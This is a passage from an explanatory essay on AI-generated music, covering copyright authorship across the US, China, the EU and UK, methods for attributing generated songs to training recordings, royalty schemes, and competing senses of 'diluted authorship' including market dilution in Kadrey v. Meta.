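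The Office also accepts that future systems might give users enough control to count as authors, though it adds that systems that automatically rewrite prompts may give them less. Three law professors, Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Sprigman and Matthew Sag, had argued that a sufficiently detailed prompt should already be enough. Hypebot's *Why AI Song Generators Don't Grant Copyright* (2026) attributes the authorship gap to product design. This fits the Office's reasoning, because a generator that let users set the melody note by note would give them a much better claim to authorship.

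### What a musician can still protect

A person who puts their own work into an AI system remains the author of whatever part of it is still perceptible in the output. The artist Kris Kashtanova drew a masked face with roses by hand and had a system turn it into a realistic image. The Copyright Office registered the result, but only for the parts of the drawing that remained clearly perceptible, and excluded the lighting and three-dimensional look. By the same reasoning, someone who hums a tune into Suno should have copyright in the tune if listeners can still hear it in the song, and someone who supplies their own lyrics keeps copyright in them.

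People can also protect a creative selection and arrangement of generated material, or creative changes to it. For Kashtanova's comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*, the Office had earlier accepted copyright in the text and the arrangement of words and pictures, but not in the individual AI images. Bob Sturm's sample-based track "Peace is the Way" looks like a good candidate for similar treatment.

However, the Office generally won't accept an arrangement of only two or three elements, and the congressional report it relies on gives a composition made of words and music as an example of too few. A lyricist therefore can't gain rights over a generated tune simply by combining it with their own words.

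Using AI as a tool doesn't affect copyright. The country singer Randy Travis lost most of his speech after a stroke in 2013. For "Where That Came From" (2024), another singer recorded the vocal, and Travis's producers transformed it with an AI model of Travis's voice. The U.S. Copyright Office registered the recording. People had made the expressive choices in the performance, and the AI model made it sound like Travis.

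Applicants have to disclose any AI-generated material that is more than trivial and say what they contributed themselves. By January 2025 the Office had registered hundreds of works on this basis.

### Six hundred prompts in Colorado, 150 in Beijing

Jason Allen has gone to court to challenge the Office's view of prompting. His picture *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, made with the image generator Midjourney, won a digital art prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. He had used as many as 600 prompts, according to Knowing Machines' *Registration of "Théâtre D'opéra Spatial"*, but the Office refused to register the picture because he wouldn't disclaim the AI-generated parts.

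Allen argues that the Office applied the wrong legal standard. In January 2026, the Office asked the federal court in Colorado to rule in its favour without a trial (*Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2026). The case was still undecided in early July, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026). Unlike Thaler, Allen says that he is the author, so a ruling would be directly relevant to people who spend days prompting for a song.

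In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court decided a similar case the other way. A man had made an image with Stable Diffusion by selecting more than 150 prompts and then adjusting the results. The court found that the image reflected his "intellectual achievements" and personal expression, and held that he was its author. Both the court and the U.S. Copyright Office start from the principle that an author must be human, but they disagree about whether prompting counts as authorship.

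The ruling doesn't bind other Chinese courts. A court in Zhangjiagang later refused protection for AI-generated pictures of butterfly-shaped chairs because it found too little individual expression in the user's prompts. Japan's guidelines fall somewhere in between. They list the number of attempts as a factor, along with the content of the instructions, the selection among outputs and any later changes by hand.

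### The European Union and the United Kingdom

In the European Union, a work is original if it is its "author's own intellectual creation", a standard that the EU's Court of Justice applied broadly in *Infopaq* (2009). In *Painer* (2011), a case about a portrait photograph, the court explained that a photographer can meet this standard by making free and creative choices about the pose, lighting, framing and printing, which give the picture a "personal touch". This is close to the American reasoning about the photograph of Oscar Wilde. In a 2024 survey, EU governments shared the view that AI-generated content can qualify only if the human input was significant. Whether eighty rounds of prompting count as free and creative choices about a melody is still an open question.

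The United Kingdom has an unusual rule for literary, dramatic, musical and artistic works that a computer generates without a human author. Section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 treats whoever made the "arrangements necessary for the creation of the work" as the author. Protection lasts 50 years.

When someone uses Suno, it isn't obvious who made the necessary arrangements for the song. The prompter arranged for this particular song, but the company arranged nearly everything that made it possible. The closest British precedent is *Nova Productions v Mazooma Games* (2006), about the images in a pool video game. The judge held that the game's designer had made the necessary arrangements, and that the player, whose shots determined which images appeared, had contributed nothing artistic. This favours Suno over someone who types one line, but someone who writes detailed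 instructions does more than the player did.

The rule also fits badly with the requirement that a work be original. British courts now use the European standard, which requires a work to be its author's own intellectual creation, and it is hard to see how a work with no human author could meet it. The government reviewed section 9(3) in 2021 and kept it, partly because there was no evidence from AI cases about its effects. In December 2024 it opened a new consultation that included abolition as an option.

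Abolition would affect compositions but not necessarily recordings. Under British law the author of a sound recording is its producer, the person who makes the necessary arrangements for it, and recordings don't have to be original in the way that songs do. The EU gives record producers a comparable right, separate from authors' copyright, though lawyers disagree about whether it covers sounds that nobody performed. The recording of a generated song could therefore be protected even if the tune isn't.

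### The three musicians, layer by layer

Musician A types one line, B writes lyrics and edits one of eighty versions, and C writes and sings a song with generated strings. The table shows what each would probably be the author of under the US Copyright Office's approach.

| | Lyrics | Composition | Recording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| B | All of them | Only B's own creative changes to the tune | Only B's creative editing or arrangement |
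| C | All of them | Everything except the string part | Everything except the generated strings |

In practice B is better off than the table suggests. Anyone who copies the whole song also copies B's words, so B can object. But if someone wrote new lyrics to the generated melody and released the result, B could object only if they had also taken B's changes. A couldn't stop anyone from copying even the whole song.

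In Britain, A might count as the author of all three layers if A, rather than Suno, made the necessary arrangements. B would be the author of the lyrics under the ordinary rules and might also be the author of the music under section 9(3). A Beijing court might accept B as the author of the music if B could document a long series of choices, but it probably wouldn't accept A on the basis of a single line. C's position is much the same everywhere.

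### Owning a song without being its author

Companies that offer music generators often state in their terms of service that users own their songs, but owning a song is different from being its author. A songwriter who sells a catalogue is still the author of every song in it, even though the buyer now owns them.

In 2024, Suno's terms assigned the company's rights in a song to users who had a paid subscription when they made it. Suno kept the rights to songs from free accounts, which users could share only for non-commercial purposes. It also said it couldn't promise that any copyright would exist in the output, and a company can only assign rights that it has. If nobody is the author of A's song under American law, a subscription gives A permission from Suno to sell the song, but no copyright to stop a stranger from copying it. The contract can't stop the stranger either, because it binds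 only A and Suno.

The terms also can't protect a user if a song copies someone else's work. In July 2026 a German court ruled that Suno had violated copyrights and must disclose the revenue it had made from the violations, according to Claims Journal's *German Court Rules AI Music Firm Suno Broke Copyright Rules* (2026). The case concerned infringement and didn't settle who the author of a generated song is.

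### The right to be named

Many countries also give authors moral rights, which protect their personal connection to a work rather than their income from it. Article 6bis of the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, requires member countries to let authors claim authorship of their work and object to distortions that would harm their honour or reputation, even after they have sold the economic rights.

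The United States joined the convention in 1989 but does little to enforce this right for music. The Visual Artists Rights Act of 1990 gives a right of attribution only to makers of certain visual works, such as paintings and limited-edition photographs. Some authors had tried to use trademark law against people who presented the authors' work as their own, but the Supreme Court largely ruled this out in *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003). It held that the "origin" of goods means whoever produced the physical goods, not whoever had the ideas in them. Another law prohibits removing an author's name from a work, but only if the person doing it knows, or has good reason to know, that it will help someone infringe copyright. American songwriters therefore rely mostly on contracts and industry custom for their credits. If a label left C's name off the song, C's best hope would probably be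 the recording contract.

British law gives composers a right to be identified if they formally assert it, but this right doesn't cover computer-generated works. So A could be the legal author of a song in Britain and own it for 50 years without any right to be named.

Article 6bis also does little to stop people from claiming too much credit. It lets authors insist on being named but gives listeners no right to an accurate credit. American law makes it an offence to lie about a material fact in a copyright application, with a fine of up to $2,500. But A doesn't need to register a copyright to put "written by A" on a streaming service.

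### What legal authorship can settle

Courts and copyright offices can decide who may license a song, who may sue over it and, to some extent, who may insist on being named. Their decisions don't settle who deserves to be called its author, because the law often gives that title to people who made none of the creative decisions. In the United States, an employer is legally the author of what its staff write as part of their jobs, so a company can be the author of a jingle. In Britain, a producer can be the author of a recording without playing or singing on it. Both rules are useful because they give buyers and courts a definite owner to deal with, but they don't show who made the music.

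Legal authorship also varies between countries. B's eighty versions might make B the composer in Beijing but not in Washington, even though B did the same work. A refusal in Washington would mean that American copyright does not protect B's contribution to the melody, but B may still have shaped the song in ways that listeners care about.

The Copyright Office's method is more helpful here than its decisions. The Office separates the words from the tune and the sound and asks what B contributed to each, rather than whether B is the author of "the song" as a whole. A credit written the same way, such as "lyrics and editing by B, music generated with Suno", would be accurate in every country, whatever its courts decided about the copyright.

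## Crediting the musicians whose recordings trained the system

The credit "lyrics and editing by B, music generated with Suno" is accurate about B, but it leaves out everyone whose recordings Suno learned from. Whether they belong there depends on what a credit is for. A credit can record at least three things:

- Authorship: who made the song.
- Contribution: who did some of the work on it, or supplied material that is in it. A session drummer contributes, and so does the singer on a sample, usually without being an author.
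- Influence: whose earlier music affected how it turned out. The Beatles have influenced thousands of songs that they had no part in.

Album credits normally cover authors and contributors. Musicians mention their influences in interviews, if at all, and don't pay them.

### Co-writers, sampled artists or influences

The case for calling the musicians co-writers is that neither A nor Suno's developers wrote the melody of A's song about a lost dog, and the system would produce noise if it had no recordings to learn from. Together, the musicians supplied more of the song than most co-writers do. But hardly any of them made a difference individually, and none was trying to write this song, so they don't meet the usual tests of co-authorship.

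Memorised songs are an exception. In the German case against Suno, the court held that Suno's models had memorised six musical works and reproduced them in their outputs, according to *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The judgment isn't final. But if a system reproduces someone's tune, that person is the author of the tune, whatever prompt the user typed.

Sampling is a better comparison in one respect, because AI developers, like producers who sample, copy actual recordings and make money from the result, and the performers have no say in what comes out. In *Attribution-by-Design*, Morreale, Hutiri and colleagues (2025) point to sampling as a precedent for payment, since artists already earn money when a sample of theirs contributes to a new work. However, a sample is still present in the finished track, so a producer who removes Gregory Coleman's drumming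 has no drums. Suno's developers could probably have left out almost any single recording without anyone noticing.

The third comparison is with a young songwriter who learns from other people's records and owes them nothing. It describes fairly well how the recordings affect a single generated song, because the system mostly picks up general patterns that many recordings share. But the songwriter can say who influenced her, can write only a limited number of songs, and doesn't copy tens of millions of recordings to build a product that competes with them. The comparison is a reason not to list the musicians as makers of the song, but a weak reason not to pay them.

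The musicians seem best described as contributors to the system and influences on its songs. Their claim to payment rests mainly on their contribution to the system, which they made once, before anyone typed a prompt. To credit them on a particular song, someone would have to find out which of them influenced it.

### Leaving one recording out

Training-data attribution means estimating how far particular recordings used to train a system shaped a particular output. The ideal method would be to train the system twice, once on everything and once without the recording in question, and compare how well each version fits the generated song. Developers measure fit with a number called the loss, which is lower the better a model predicts or reconstructs a piece of music. The leave-one-out influence of a recording on a song is then:

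influence = (loss on the song without the recording) − (loss on the song with everything)

If the loss on the song is 2.00 for the full model and 2.06 for the model trained without the recording, the recording's influence is 0.06. A negative score means the model fits the song better without the recording. *Large-Scale Training Data Attribution for Music Generative Models via Unlearning* (Choi, Koo and colleagues, 2025) uses this definition. *Computational Copyright* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) uses the probability that the model would generate the song, which is roughly equivalent.

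Even an exact score would show only how much worse the model would fit this song without a given recording, not what the user would have got instead. The score is also misleading when recordings are duplicated. If a hit is in the training data twice, on an album and on a compilation, removing either copy alone changes very little, so both score close to zero even if removing both would matter a great deal. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *What's a Credit Worth?*, avoid some of these problems by removing a musician's or label's whole catalogue at once.

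Nobody can compute exact scores for a large system. Choi and colleagues at Sony AI trained their model on about 115,000 tracks, and exact scores would have required training it another 115,000 times, once for each track. Suno's training data probably runs to tens of millions of recordings, according to Complete Music Update's *Sony boffins say new tech can reveal what music went into the* (2026). Two training runs on the same data also differ slightly by chance, and this difference can easily exceed the effect of one recording.

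### Estimating influence without retraining

Influence functions replace retraining with calculus. For any piece of music, a program can work out the gradient, which describes how the loss on that piece would change if someone adjusted each of the model's numbers slightly. If the adjustments that improve the fit to a recording also improve the fit to the generated song, training on the recording probably helped to produce the song. The estimate is:

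influence ≈ (1/n) × g(song)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(recording)

Here n is the number of recordings, the two g's are the gradients, and H (the Hessian) describes how the loss curves around the trained model. Including H accounts for some adjustments mattering more than others. For a model with a billion adjustable numbers, H has a billion billion entries, so practical versions have to approximate it.

Deng and colleagues tested two such versions on models that generate notes rather than audio. They removed random groups of pieces from the training data, retrained the models, and compared the predicted effects with the actual ones. On a model fine-tuned on 28,000 pieces of transcribed pop music, the better version reached a rank correlation of 0.41, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. This is good evidence that the scores track real effects of the training data, but they aren't accurate enough to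 prove that a particular recording influenced a particular song.

Choi and colleagues used another method, called unlearning. They made the model forget the generated song, then measured which training tracks it reconstructed less well. The reverse, making the model forget a training track and checking the effect on the song, would have had to be repeated for every track. Their method assumes that influence is roughly symmetrical, so if forgetting the song makes the model worse at reconstructing a recording, then leaving that recording out of training would have damaged the song.

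As a test, the researchers had the model unlearn 40 of its own training tracks, one at a time, and checked whether the method identified the right one. At first the right track ranked around 6,600th on average, because short tracks were padded with silence and the model was largely unlearning the silence. The method worked after they corrected for this. The test shows that the method can find an exact copy, but not that it ranks weaker influences correctly, since nobody compared those scores with the results of retraining. *Training data attribution in diffusion models via mirrored unlearning and noise-consistent skew* (2026) also criticises existing unlearning methods for relying on approximations and on settings that strongly affect the result.

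Scoring one song took about five hours on eight high-end processors, at a cost Complete Music Update puts at roughly $250. Since most fully AI-generated tracks on Tidal went three months without a play, the calculation would usually cost more than the song earned.

### Why similarity isn't influence

The easiest method is to check which existing recordings the generated song resembles. A program turns each piece of audio into a list of numbers and measures how close the lists are. Anyone can do this without the developer's cooperation, and a long, unusual passage that matches can be strong evidence of copying.

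But similarity doesn't show causation. Suppose a generated song sounds very like a demo tape that has been in a drummer's attic since 1974. The tape can't have influenced the song, because no developer ever had it. Both may be twelve-bar blues with a loud organ. A recording in the training data can also resemble the song without having influenced it, if the system learned the pattern from thousands of others. As Morreale and colleagues put it, even if a song resembles one recording more than another, it doesn't follow that the first had more influence.

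Deng and colleagues found that three measures of similarity were almost uncorrelated with the effects of retraining, with rank correlations of only 0.01 to 0.07. Similarity and estimated influence agreed on the few most influential pieces, but some pieces that sounded like the output had a negative influence on it. Others sounded nothing like the output but scored highly for influence. When the researchers removed these "hidden influencers" and retrained the model, it became worse at producing that output. Perhaps a model learns something general from such pieces, such as how a verse leads into a chorus.

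Yu and Liu (2026), in *TrueMuse*, tested attribution methods that don't look inside the model. They fine-tuned 648 models on samples they had chosen, so they knew the fine-tuning data, and generated over 95,000 pieces with them. The methods' performance varied substantially between settings, such as tracing a melody and tracing an artist's style.

### Dividing 100 dollars

Suppose a company sets aside 100 dollars from a song for the owners of three recordings, P, Q and R. To pay by influence, it divides each recording's influence score by the total, 0.10. To pay by similarity, it does the same with the similarity scores, which total 2.0.

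| Recording | Influence | Payment by influence | Similarity | Payment by similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 0.06 | $60 | 0.9 | $45 |
| Q | 0.03 | $30 | 0.2 | $10 |
| R | 0.01 | $10 | 0.9 | $45 |

Under a similarity scheme, Q, a hidden influencer, would lose two thirds of its money, and R would get as much as P just for sounding like the song.

Payment by influence also has problems. Scores of 0.0006, 0.0003 and 0.0001 would produce the same payments, even though the song would hardly have depended on any of the three recordings. If R's score were −0.01, the formula would give P $75 and Q $37.50, and R would owe $12.50. Somebody has to decide how to handle such cases, because the measurements don't determine the answer.

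It also matters whether a recording influenced this song in particular or everything the system makes. Suppose P scores 0.05 on every other song, so that only 0.01 of its score here is specific to this one. If Q and R have no general influence, paying by specific influence would give P $20, Q $60 and R $20. Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity*, found this kind of general influence in practice. They separated scores into parts common to all outputs, shared by a group of outputs, and specific to one output. Across four music models and nine versions of the attribution methods, the common part accounted for between 1.4 and 65 percent of the variation in scores. When they removed the recordings with the highest common scores and retrained, the model fitted its outputs less well than after a random removal, so this influence is real. But it is a contribution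 to the system as a whole, and naming P as an influence on every song would not tell listeners anything about a particular song.

A single score also doesn't show what the system took from a recording. In *ARIA* (a diagnostic tool, not the Australian trade association), Han, Panahi and Tatar (2026) looked at the 300 pieces that each method ranked highest for a generated piano piece. For one method, the harmonies in these pieces were much more similar than in a random group, but the rhythms were hardly more similar. A credit based on that method would therefore mostly reflect harmony, and the public would have no way of knowing this.

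Zhang and colleagues asked whether the estimates are good enough to base royalties on. They fine-tuned an audio generator on 22 artists' catalogues, then repeated this 22 times, each time leaving out one catalogue to measure its actual influence. Two attribution methods ranked the catalogues about equally well, but their scores differed in scale by a factor of about a thousand. A uniform difference in scale would not affect how a fixed fund is divided, but the methods also disagreed about whether several catalogues had a positive or negative influence.

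At most one of 22 catalogues had scores precise enough for a royalty to work better than a fixed fee. The researchers calculate that the signal-to-noise ratio would have to be 25 to 40 times higher to close half the gap to perfect attribution. These results depend on assumptions about how much musicians dislike unpredictable income, and on treating a close match between payment and contribution as a goal. In the same model, a platform seeking only profit would always choose the fixed fee.

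*Attribution, Compensation, and Economics* (2026), by lawyers at Venable, argues that attribution needs only to be fit for purpose, because the music business already divides money using samples and proxies. That is a fair point about payment, but a collecting society that estimates radio plays from a sample of broadcasts can check its estimate by counting more broadcasts. A similar check on a large generative system would require retraining that nobody can afford.

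The rule for dividing the money can also matter as much as the influence scores. In a simulation by Deng and colleagues, paying only the most influential piece for each output gave the top 1 percent of pieces about 60 percent of the money, while splitting it equally among the 500 most influential pieces gave the top 1 percent 2.6 percent.

### Recording what goes into a song

Morreale and colleagues, also at Sony AI, propose having users choose their influences, which would avoid most of the guesswork. A user would pick one or more reference songs from a catalogue, perhaps one for the guitar sound and another for the mood, and the system would base the new song on them. A record of these choices would show the service whom to name and pay. The user could also say honestly which songs influenced theirs, as a songwriter can.

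Musicians would decide in advance which songs to offer and for what uses. They might allow private use but not commercial release, and could withdraw permission later. Their consent matters because a credit can harm a musician who never agreed to it. Han and colleagues' paper on ARIA describes how the folk musician Murphy Campbell found AI-generated covers of her performances on Spotify in January 2026. Someone had made them from her YouTube videos and added to the harm by uploading them under her name. The covers kept reappearing after she reported them.

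A record of inputs proves that somebody selected a song, but not that the song affected the result. Kim and colleagues tested for such an effect in October 2026 with MixAudio, a generator that takes only audio as input. It produces separate instrumental parts, such as guitar and keyboard, and can generate several at once. Each part is meant to take its sound from its own clip of one or two seconds, and its harmony from a mix of the other instruments, when there is one. The system logs both inputs.

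The researchers generated about 15,000 parts, then swapped one input at a time. When they replaced the clip, the new part's timbre became less similar to the original clip (from 0.92 to 0.64) and more similar to the replacement (from 0.63 to 0.89), while the harmony still followed the backing mix. When they replaced the mix, the harmony followed the new one and the timbre barely changed. Harmony scores rose from 0.00 to 0.21, close to the 0.20 that real parts score against their own backing. This is much better evidence of influence than similarity alone, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and observed the effect.

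The researchers also checked whether the system was reproducing training recordings that weren't in the log. Four search tools compared 994 generated parts with the training data and flagged 171. Three people listened to the flagged parts and judged that 32 reproduced a training recording. In 31 of these, the match was a second copy of the recording the clip came from, with the same owner, so the log already listed the right person. The remaining part copied a recording that wasn't in the log. The system copied it again in all eight attempts with the same inputs, but never when the researchers removed the backing mix.

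One of the search tools, musicDNA, found 29 of the 32 reproductions, more than any other, though 30 of the 59 parts it flagged were false alarms. Neutune, a company in Seoul, makes both musicDNA and MixAudio, and 12 of the 13 authors work there. The three listeners were authors too, although they didn't know which tool had flagged each part. The input-swapping results rely on automatic measurements, so they are less exposed to this conflict of interest than the audit.

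The count of one is a minimum, because nobody listened to the parts that no tool flagged. The audit also left out bass and drums, and it couldn't test vocals because MixAudio doesn't generate them. Other researchers have used lyrics to get commercial systems to reproduce songs from their training data. The results apply only to one model trained on one licensed catalogue.

The log also covers only the inputs. MixAudio learned to play guitar parts from many musicians before anyone gave it a clip, and most of them will not appear in the log for a given song. Morreale and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their own proposal and suggest paying for training separately, either at a flat rate or using the uncertain estimates available now. Separate payment fits the distinction between contributing to a system and influencing a song, and a flat rate would avoid measuring every recording's influence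 on every output.

### Licences, CoSo and Holly+

Some collecting societies, which gather royalties for songwriters, are already building attribution into licences. In September 2025 the Swedish society STIM launched what it called the world's first AI licence for music. The licence combines fees with a share of revenue and requires AI companies to use software that traces outputs to songs. SOCAN, its Canadian counterpart, has announced a collaboration with the company Musical AI on attribution and payment. *From Generation to Attribution*, the 2025 paper on Neutune's earlier design, goes further by proposing a payment every time the system uses a stored piece of music.

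Such schemes could give people a reason to cheat. *Attribution-Based Compensation Is Incentive-Incompatible for LLMs* (2026) makes this objection to paying by attribution for language models. A scheme is incentive-incompatible if people do better by gaming it than by taking part honestly. In music, paying by similarity would reward anyone who registered thousands of generic tracks, since almost any output would resemble some of them. Zhang and colleagues therefore want someone other than the musicians to control or audit the scores.

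Attribution is much easier if the original recordings stay intact. CoSo, an app that the sample company Splice released in 2022, combines existing loops that sound good together. Detweiler and colleagues point out that the app keeps track of which loops it has used, so the musicians who made them can get money and credit. These musicians are contributors in the ordinary sense, because their playing is in the track. But the credit may not reach the released song, because Splice licenses its samples royalty-free and a user who turns the loops into a song can usually release it without naming anyone.

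In 2021, the American composer Holly Herndon released Holly+, a model of her own voice, for public use. Anyone could upload music and get it back sung in something like her voice. People could also submit finished works for approval to a group that managed the voice. When the group sold an approved work, its maker received half of the money, the group 40 percent and Herndon 10 percent. Herndon was named and paid for the voice but did not claim to have written the music.

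Holly+ needs no influence scores because the source of its voice is already known. A choir could likewise share a model of its members' voices and list their names. Suno could in principle publish the name of every musician in its training data, but the list would be the same for every song, so it wouldn't show who influenced a particular one.

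## Five meanings of diluted authorship, and whether each is happening

If Suno published the name of every musician in its training data, a listener might well feel that nobody on so long a list had much to do with the song. That is one thing people can mean when they say that AI dilutes authorship. There are at least four others, and Detweiler and colleagues, who raised the worry in 2022, don't choose between them:

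- Division: a song has more contributors, so each has a smaller share in it.
- Lower threshold: people get called authors for doing less.
- Missing responsibility: nobody can answer for why the song is the way it is.
- Crowding: human-made music becomes a smaller part of what is available.
- Weaker signal: an artist's name tells a listener less about how the music was made.

Any of these can happen without the others. For example, a record label that hides a ghostwriter weakens the signal but doesn't crowd anyone out. A million generated songs would crowd a catalogue even if they were all clearly labelled and misled no one.

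### Division

The argument from division goes like this:

1. Each song has a fixed amount of authorship, which its contributors share.
2. The more contributors there are, the less each one gets.
3. A generated song has far more contributors than an ordinary one, because the developers and the musicians in the training data count too.
4. So nobody has more than a sliver of the authorship of a generated song.

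Royalties do work this way. "Uptown Funk" (2014), by Mark Ronson and Bruno Mars, had six credited writers until 2015, when five more were added because the song resembled the Gap Band's "Oops Up Side Your Head". The new writers got 17 percent of the songwriting income, which left less for the original six. But the new credits didn't change how much of the song Ronson had written. Authorship, like parenthood, doesn't seem to be a fixed quantity divided among the people who share it.

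Sharing control of a song can leave each contributor with less of it, but people still make the decisions. In a band of five, each member loses some arguments that a solo songwriter would never have had, but when the guitarist gives way to the singer, somebody in the band still decides how the song goes. Nobody decides on the melody when B, who wrote lyrics and edited one of eighty generated versions, leaves it to the system. This difference doesn't depend on the number of contributors. If a system had learned from one pianist's recordings alone, A's one-line prompt would produce a song with hardly any contributors, and A would have decided just as little about it.

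### The view that music was always collective

Some scholars would dispute that there was ever a lone author whose share could shrink. The literary historian Martha Woodmansee argued in the 1980s that the author as solitary originator was largely an invention of eighteenth-century writers trying to earn a living from their books. The sociologist Howard Becker, in *Art Worlds* (1982), described art as the joint work of everyone who makes it possible, including the people who build the instruments. Christopher Small, on whom Detweiler and colleagues draw, used the verb "musicking" for taking part in a musical performance in any way, even by listening. If they are right, authorship was shared long before AI, and AI has only made that harder to ignore.

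They are right about a lot of music. A folk song may have passed through hundreds of singers who never met, and none of them is its author in the way a songwriter is. But each singer who altered a verse was singing that song, and the next could keep the change or drop it. The musicians in the training data didn't work on A's song in this way. The collective view is a good reason to name more people in the credits, and it undermines the worry about division, but it doesn't show that a song in which nobody settled the tune is another collective work.

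The idea can also be applied too broadly. According to the essay from the University of Cape Town, fans who share and remix an artist's songs are co-authors of the artist's fame. Even if they are, that doesn't make them co-authors of the songs.

### Lower threshold

One worry is that calling someone an author will mean less, just as a university's degrees would be worth less if it awarded them for less work. On this view, the word "author" has so far implied that someone made substantial creative decisions. If people now use it for prompters who made hardly any, it implies less about everyone called an author, including C, who wrote and sang a whole song and had a system add only the strings.

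People have lowered the threshold for authorship in some places but not others. The US Copyright Office hasn't lowered it, since it wouldn't register A's song. The Beijing Internet Court accepted a prompter as an author, but only after the prompter had made a long series of choices. The threshold is lowest on streaming services, where listeners are most likely to see the credit. These services usually display whatever name the uploader supplies, so A's profile looks much like C's.

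People who value wider access to music-making, such as the Chilean producer Mauricio Bustos, welcome this, and photography gives them a precedent. *When the Studio Lets the Algorithm In* (Hayward, 2026) retells the story, possibly apocryphal, that the painter Paul Delaroche declared painting dead in 1839 after seeing an early photograph. Painting survived, and good photographers kept their standing even though anyone who takes a holiday snapshot is now its author. The title of author can cover a wide range of achievement without losing its value, as long as people can see where in that range somebody falls.

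That condition is the weak point of the comparison. People can usually recognize a snapshot, but A's song may sound as polished as C's. Hayward also doubts the comparison because a camera records the world, whereas Suno imitates creative expression and was trained on the work of musicians who never agreed to it.

Detweiler and colleagues warn that if making music takes less skill, the public may come to regard musicianship as a task for machines, and musicians may find it harder to support themselves while they learn. They also think people could gain a new appreciation of skill, but these effects would work against it.

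Authorship can also expand without getting easier. The musician Brian Eno, whom Hayward quotes, gives the example of wind chimes. Their maker chooses the pitches and the arrangement, and the wind plays the chimes. Eno claims only that the maker "built the system from which that performance emanated", not that the maker composed the performance. The composers John Supko and Bill Seaman took this approach on their album *s_traits* (2014), which they call the product of "three minds: two human, one artificial". They recorded or composed nearly 110 hours of audio, and software that Supko had written combined it into multi-track drafts. The two composers sifted through hundreds of these, chose 13 each, and developed them into the album's 26 tracks. This is a newer way of being an author, but it is at least as demanding as the old one. Eno's argument doesn't apply to A, who didn't build Suno.

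Access to the tools does not bring listeners either. According to the University of Cape Town essay, Bustos's song spread because it had Bad Bunny's recognisable voice, and online attention still goes to people who are already famous.

### Missing responsibility

If someone asks a songwriter why the last chorus moves up a key, she can usually give some reason: the song was dragging, or the singer sounded better up there. If someone asks A the same thing, the honest answer is that it came out that way. This suggests a different argument:

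1. An author is someone who can answer for why a work is the way it is.
2. In wholly generated music, nobody chose many of the features that matter, so nobody can answer for them.
3. Music of this kind is becoming common.
4. So there are more and more songs that carry an artist's name although nobody can answer for how they go.

Answering for a song in this sense has nothing to do with paying damages.

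Human artists often can't explain their choices either, but answering for a work only requires having considered it and having been able to make it differently. Paul McCartney says that the tune of "Yesterday" came to him in a dream, so he presumably couldn't say why it goes as it does. But he then spent weeks asking people whether they recognised it, replaced his placeholder words ("Scrambled eggs"), and kept the melody because he judged it right, though he could have changed any note.

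Choosing among versions lets B explain only the features that differed between them. B can say why the vocal sounds sarcastic, because B rejected the sincere ones. But if all eighty versions used the same four chords, B can't say why the song has those chords, because B had no others to reject. Asking a chatbot doesn't help, because it could write a fluent explanation of the key change in any song, including songs it had nothing to do with.

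On an ordinary record, someone can answer for almost everything, though often it isn't the star. The drummer can explain the fills and the engineer can explain the echo. Films and records also divide the work among many people, so generated music differs from them in that nobody can answer for parts of it. The 2022 paper lacked a reason for thinking that generative systems in particular dilute authorship, and this difference provides one. Of the five claims, missing responsibility is the closest to what "diluted authorship" suggests. It is true of most songs made the way A makes them, but in C's song it applies only to the strings.

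### Crowding

Crowding concerns the amount of music, not how anyone made a particular song:

1. People upload generated tracks much faster than musicians can make their own.
2. So human-made music is a falling share of what is available.
3. Listeners have limited time, and streaming services pay musicians from a limited pot.
4. So human musicians get less attention and less money.

The premises about uploads are true, since wholly generated tracks now make up around half of what some services receive. But the conclusion follows only if people play those tracks or have to get past them to find something else. American courts are now considering a version of this argument, called market dilution.

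### Market dilution in American copyright law

Most of the American lawsuits over AI training depend on fair use, a defence that permits some copying without the owner's permission. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much was copied, and the effect on the market for the original. The clearest harm to that market is substitution, since someone who can get a whole novel free from a chatbot has no need to buy it. Under the broader theory of market dilution, training can harm the market for a novel even if the system never reproduces any of it, because people can use the system to produce vast numbers of new novels of the same kind.

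The U.S. Copyright Office endorsed the theory in the pre-publication version of *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (May 2025). It said that if thousands of AI-generated romance novels go on sale, people will probably buy fewer of the human-written ones that the system was trained on. It added that generated works can also dilute royalty pools. The Office argued that the statute covers any "effect" on the potential market, but admitted that this was "uncharted territory" (quoted by the law firm Mayer Brown, 2025).

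In June 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria accepted the dilution theory in *Kadrey v. Meta*, though he decided the case in Meta's favour. Thirteen authors had sued because Meta trained its Llama language models on pirated copies of their books. Chhabria rejected their argument that Llama could reproduce their text, because Meta's expert couldn't get it to output more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any of the books. He also rejected their argument that Meta had harmed the market for licensing books as training data, holding that authors aren't entitled to control that market. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary of the case, he considered dilution "highly relevant" but found that the authors, who hadn't mentioned it in their complaint, hadn't properly argued it.

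The scale of AI output persuaded Chhabria. Legal Newsline quotes him as writing that the technology can generate "literally millions of secondary works" with a tiny fraction of the time and creativity that went into the originals. Two days earlier, Judge William Alsup had rejected the same kind of argument in a case against Anthropic. Fenwick's *Two Federal Courts Rule That Reproduction of Books to Train LLMs* recounts that Alsup compared training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write, which also produces competitors. Chhabria called the comparison "inapt" because no schoolchild can turn out countless competing books. He expected famous writers to be fairly safe, but Publishers Weekly's *Meta Wins AI Copyright Case but Judge Writes Roadmap for Authors Revenge* quotes him as saying that dilution could stop "the next Agatha Christie" from getting noticed.

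Chhabria also set out what a successful claim would need, in a passage reproduced in Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now, but Court Leaves Door Open* (2025). Plaintiffs would have to show:

- that the system can produce works of the relevant kind, now or soon;
- that those works compete with the plaintiffs' own;
- how many sales they take;
- how this compares with what would happen if the developer couldn't copy the plaintiffs' works.

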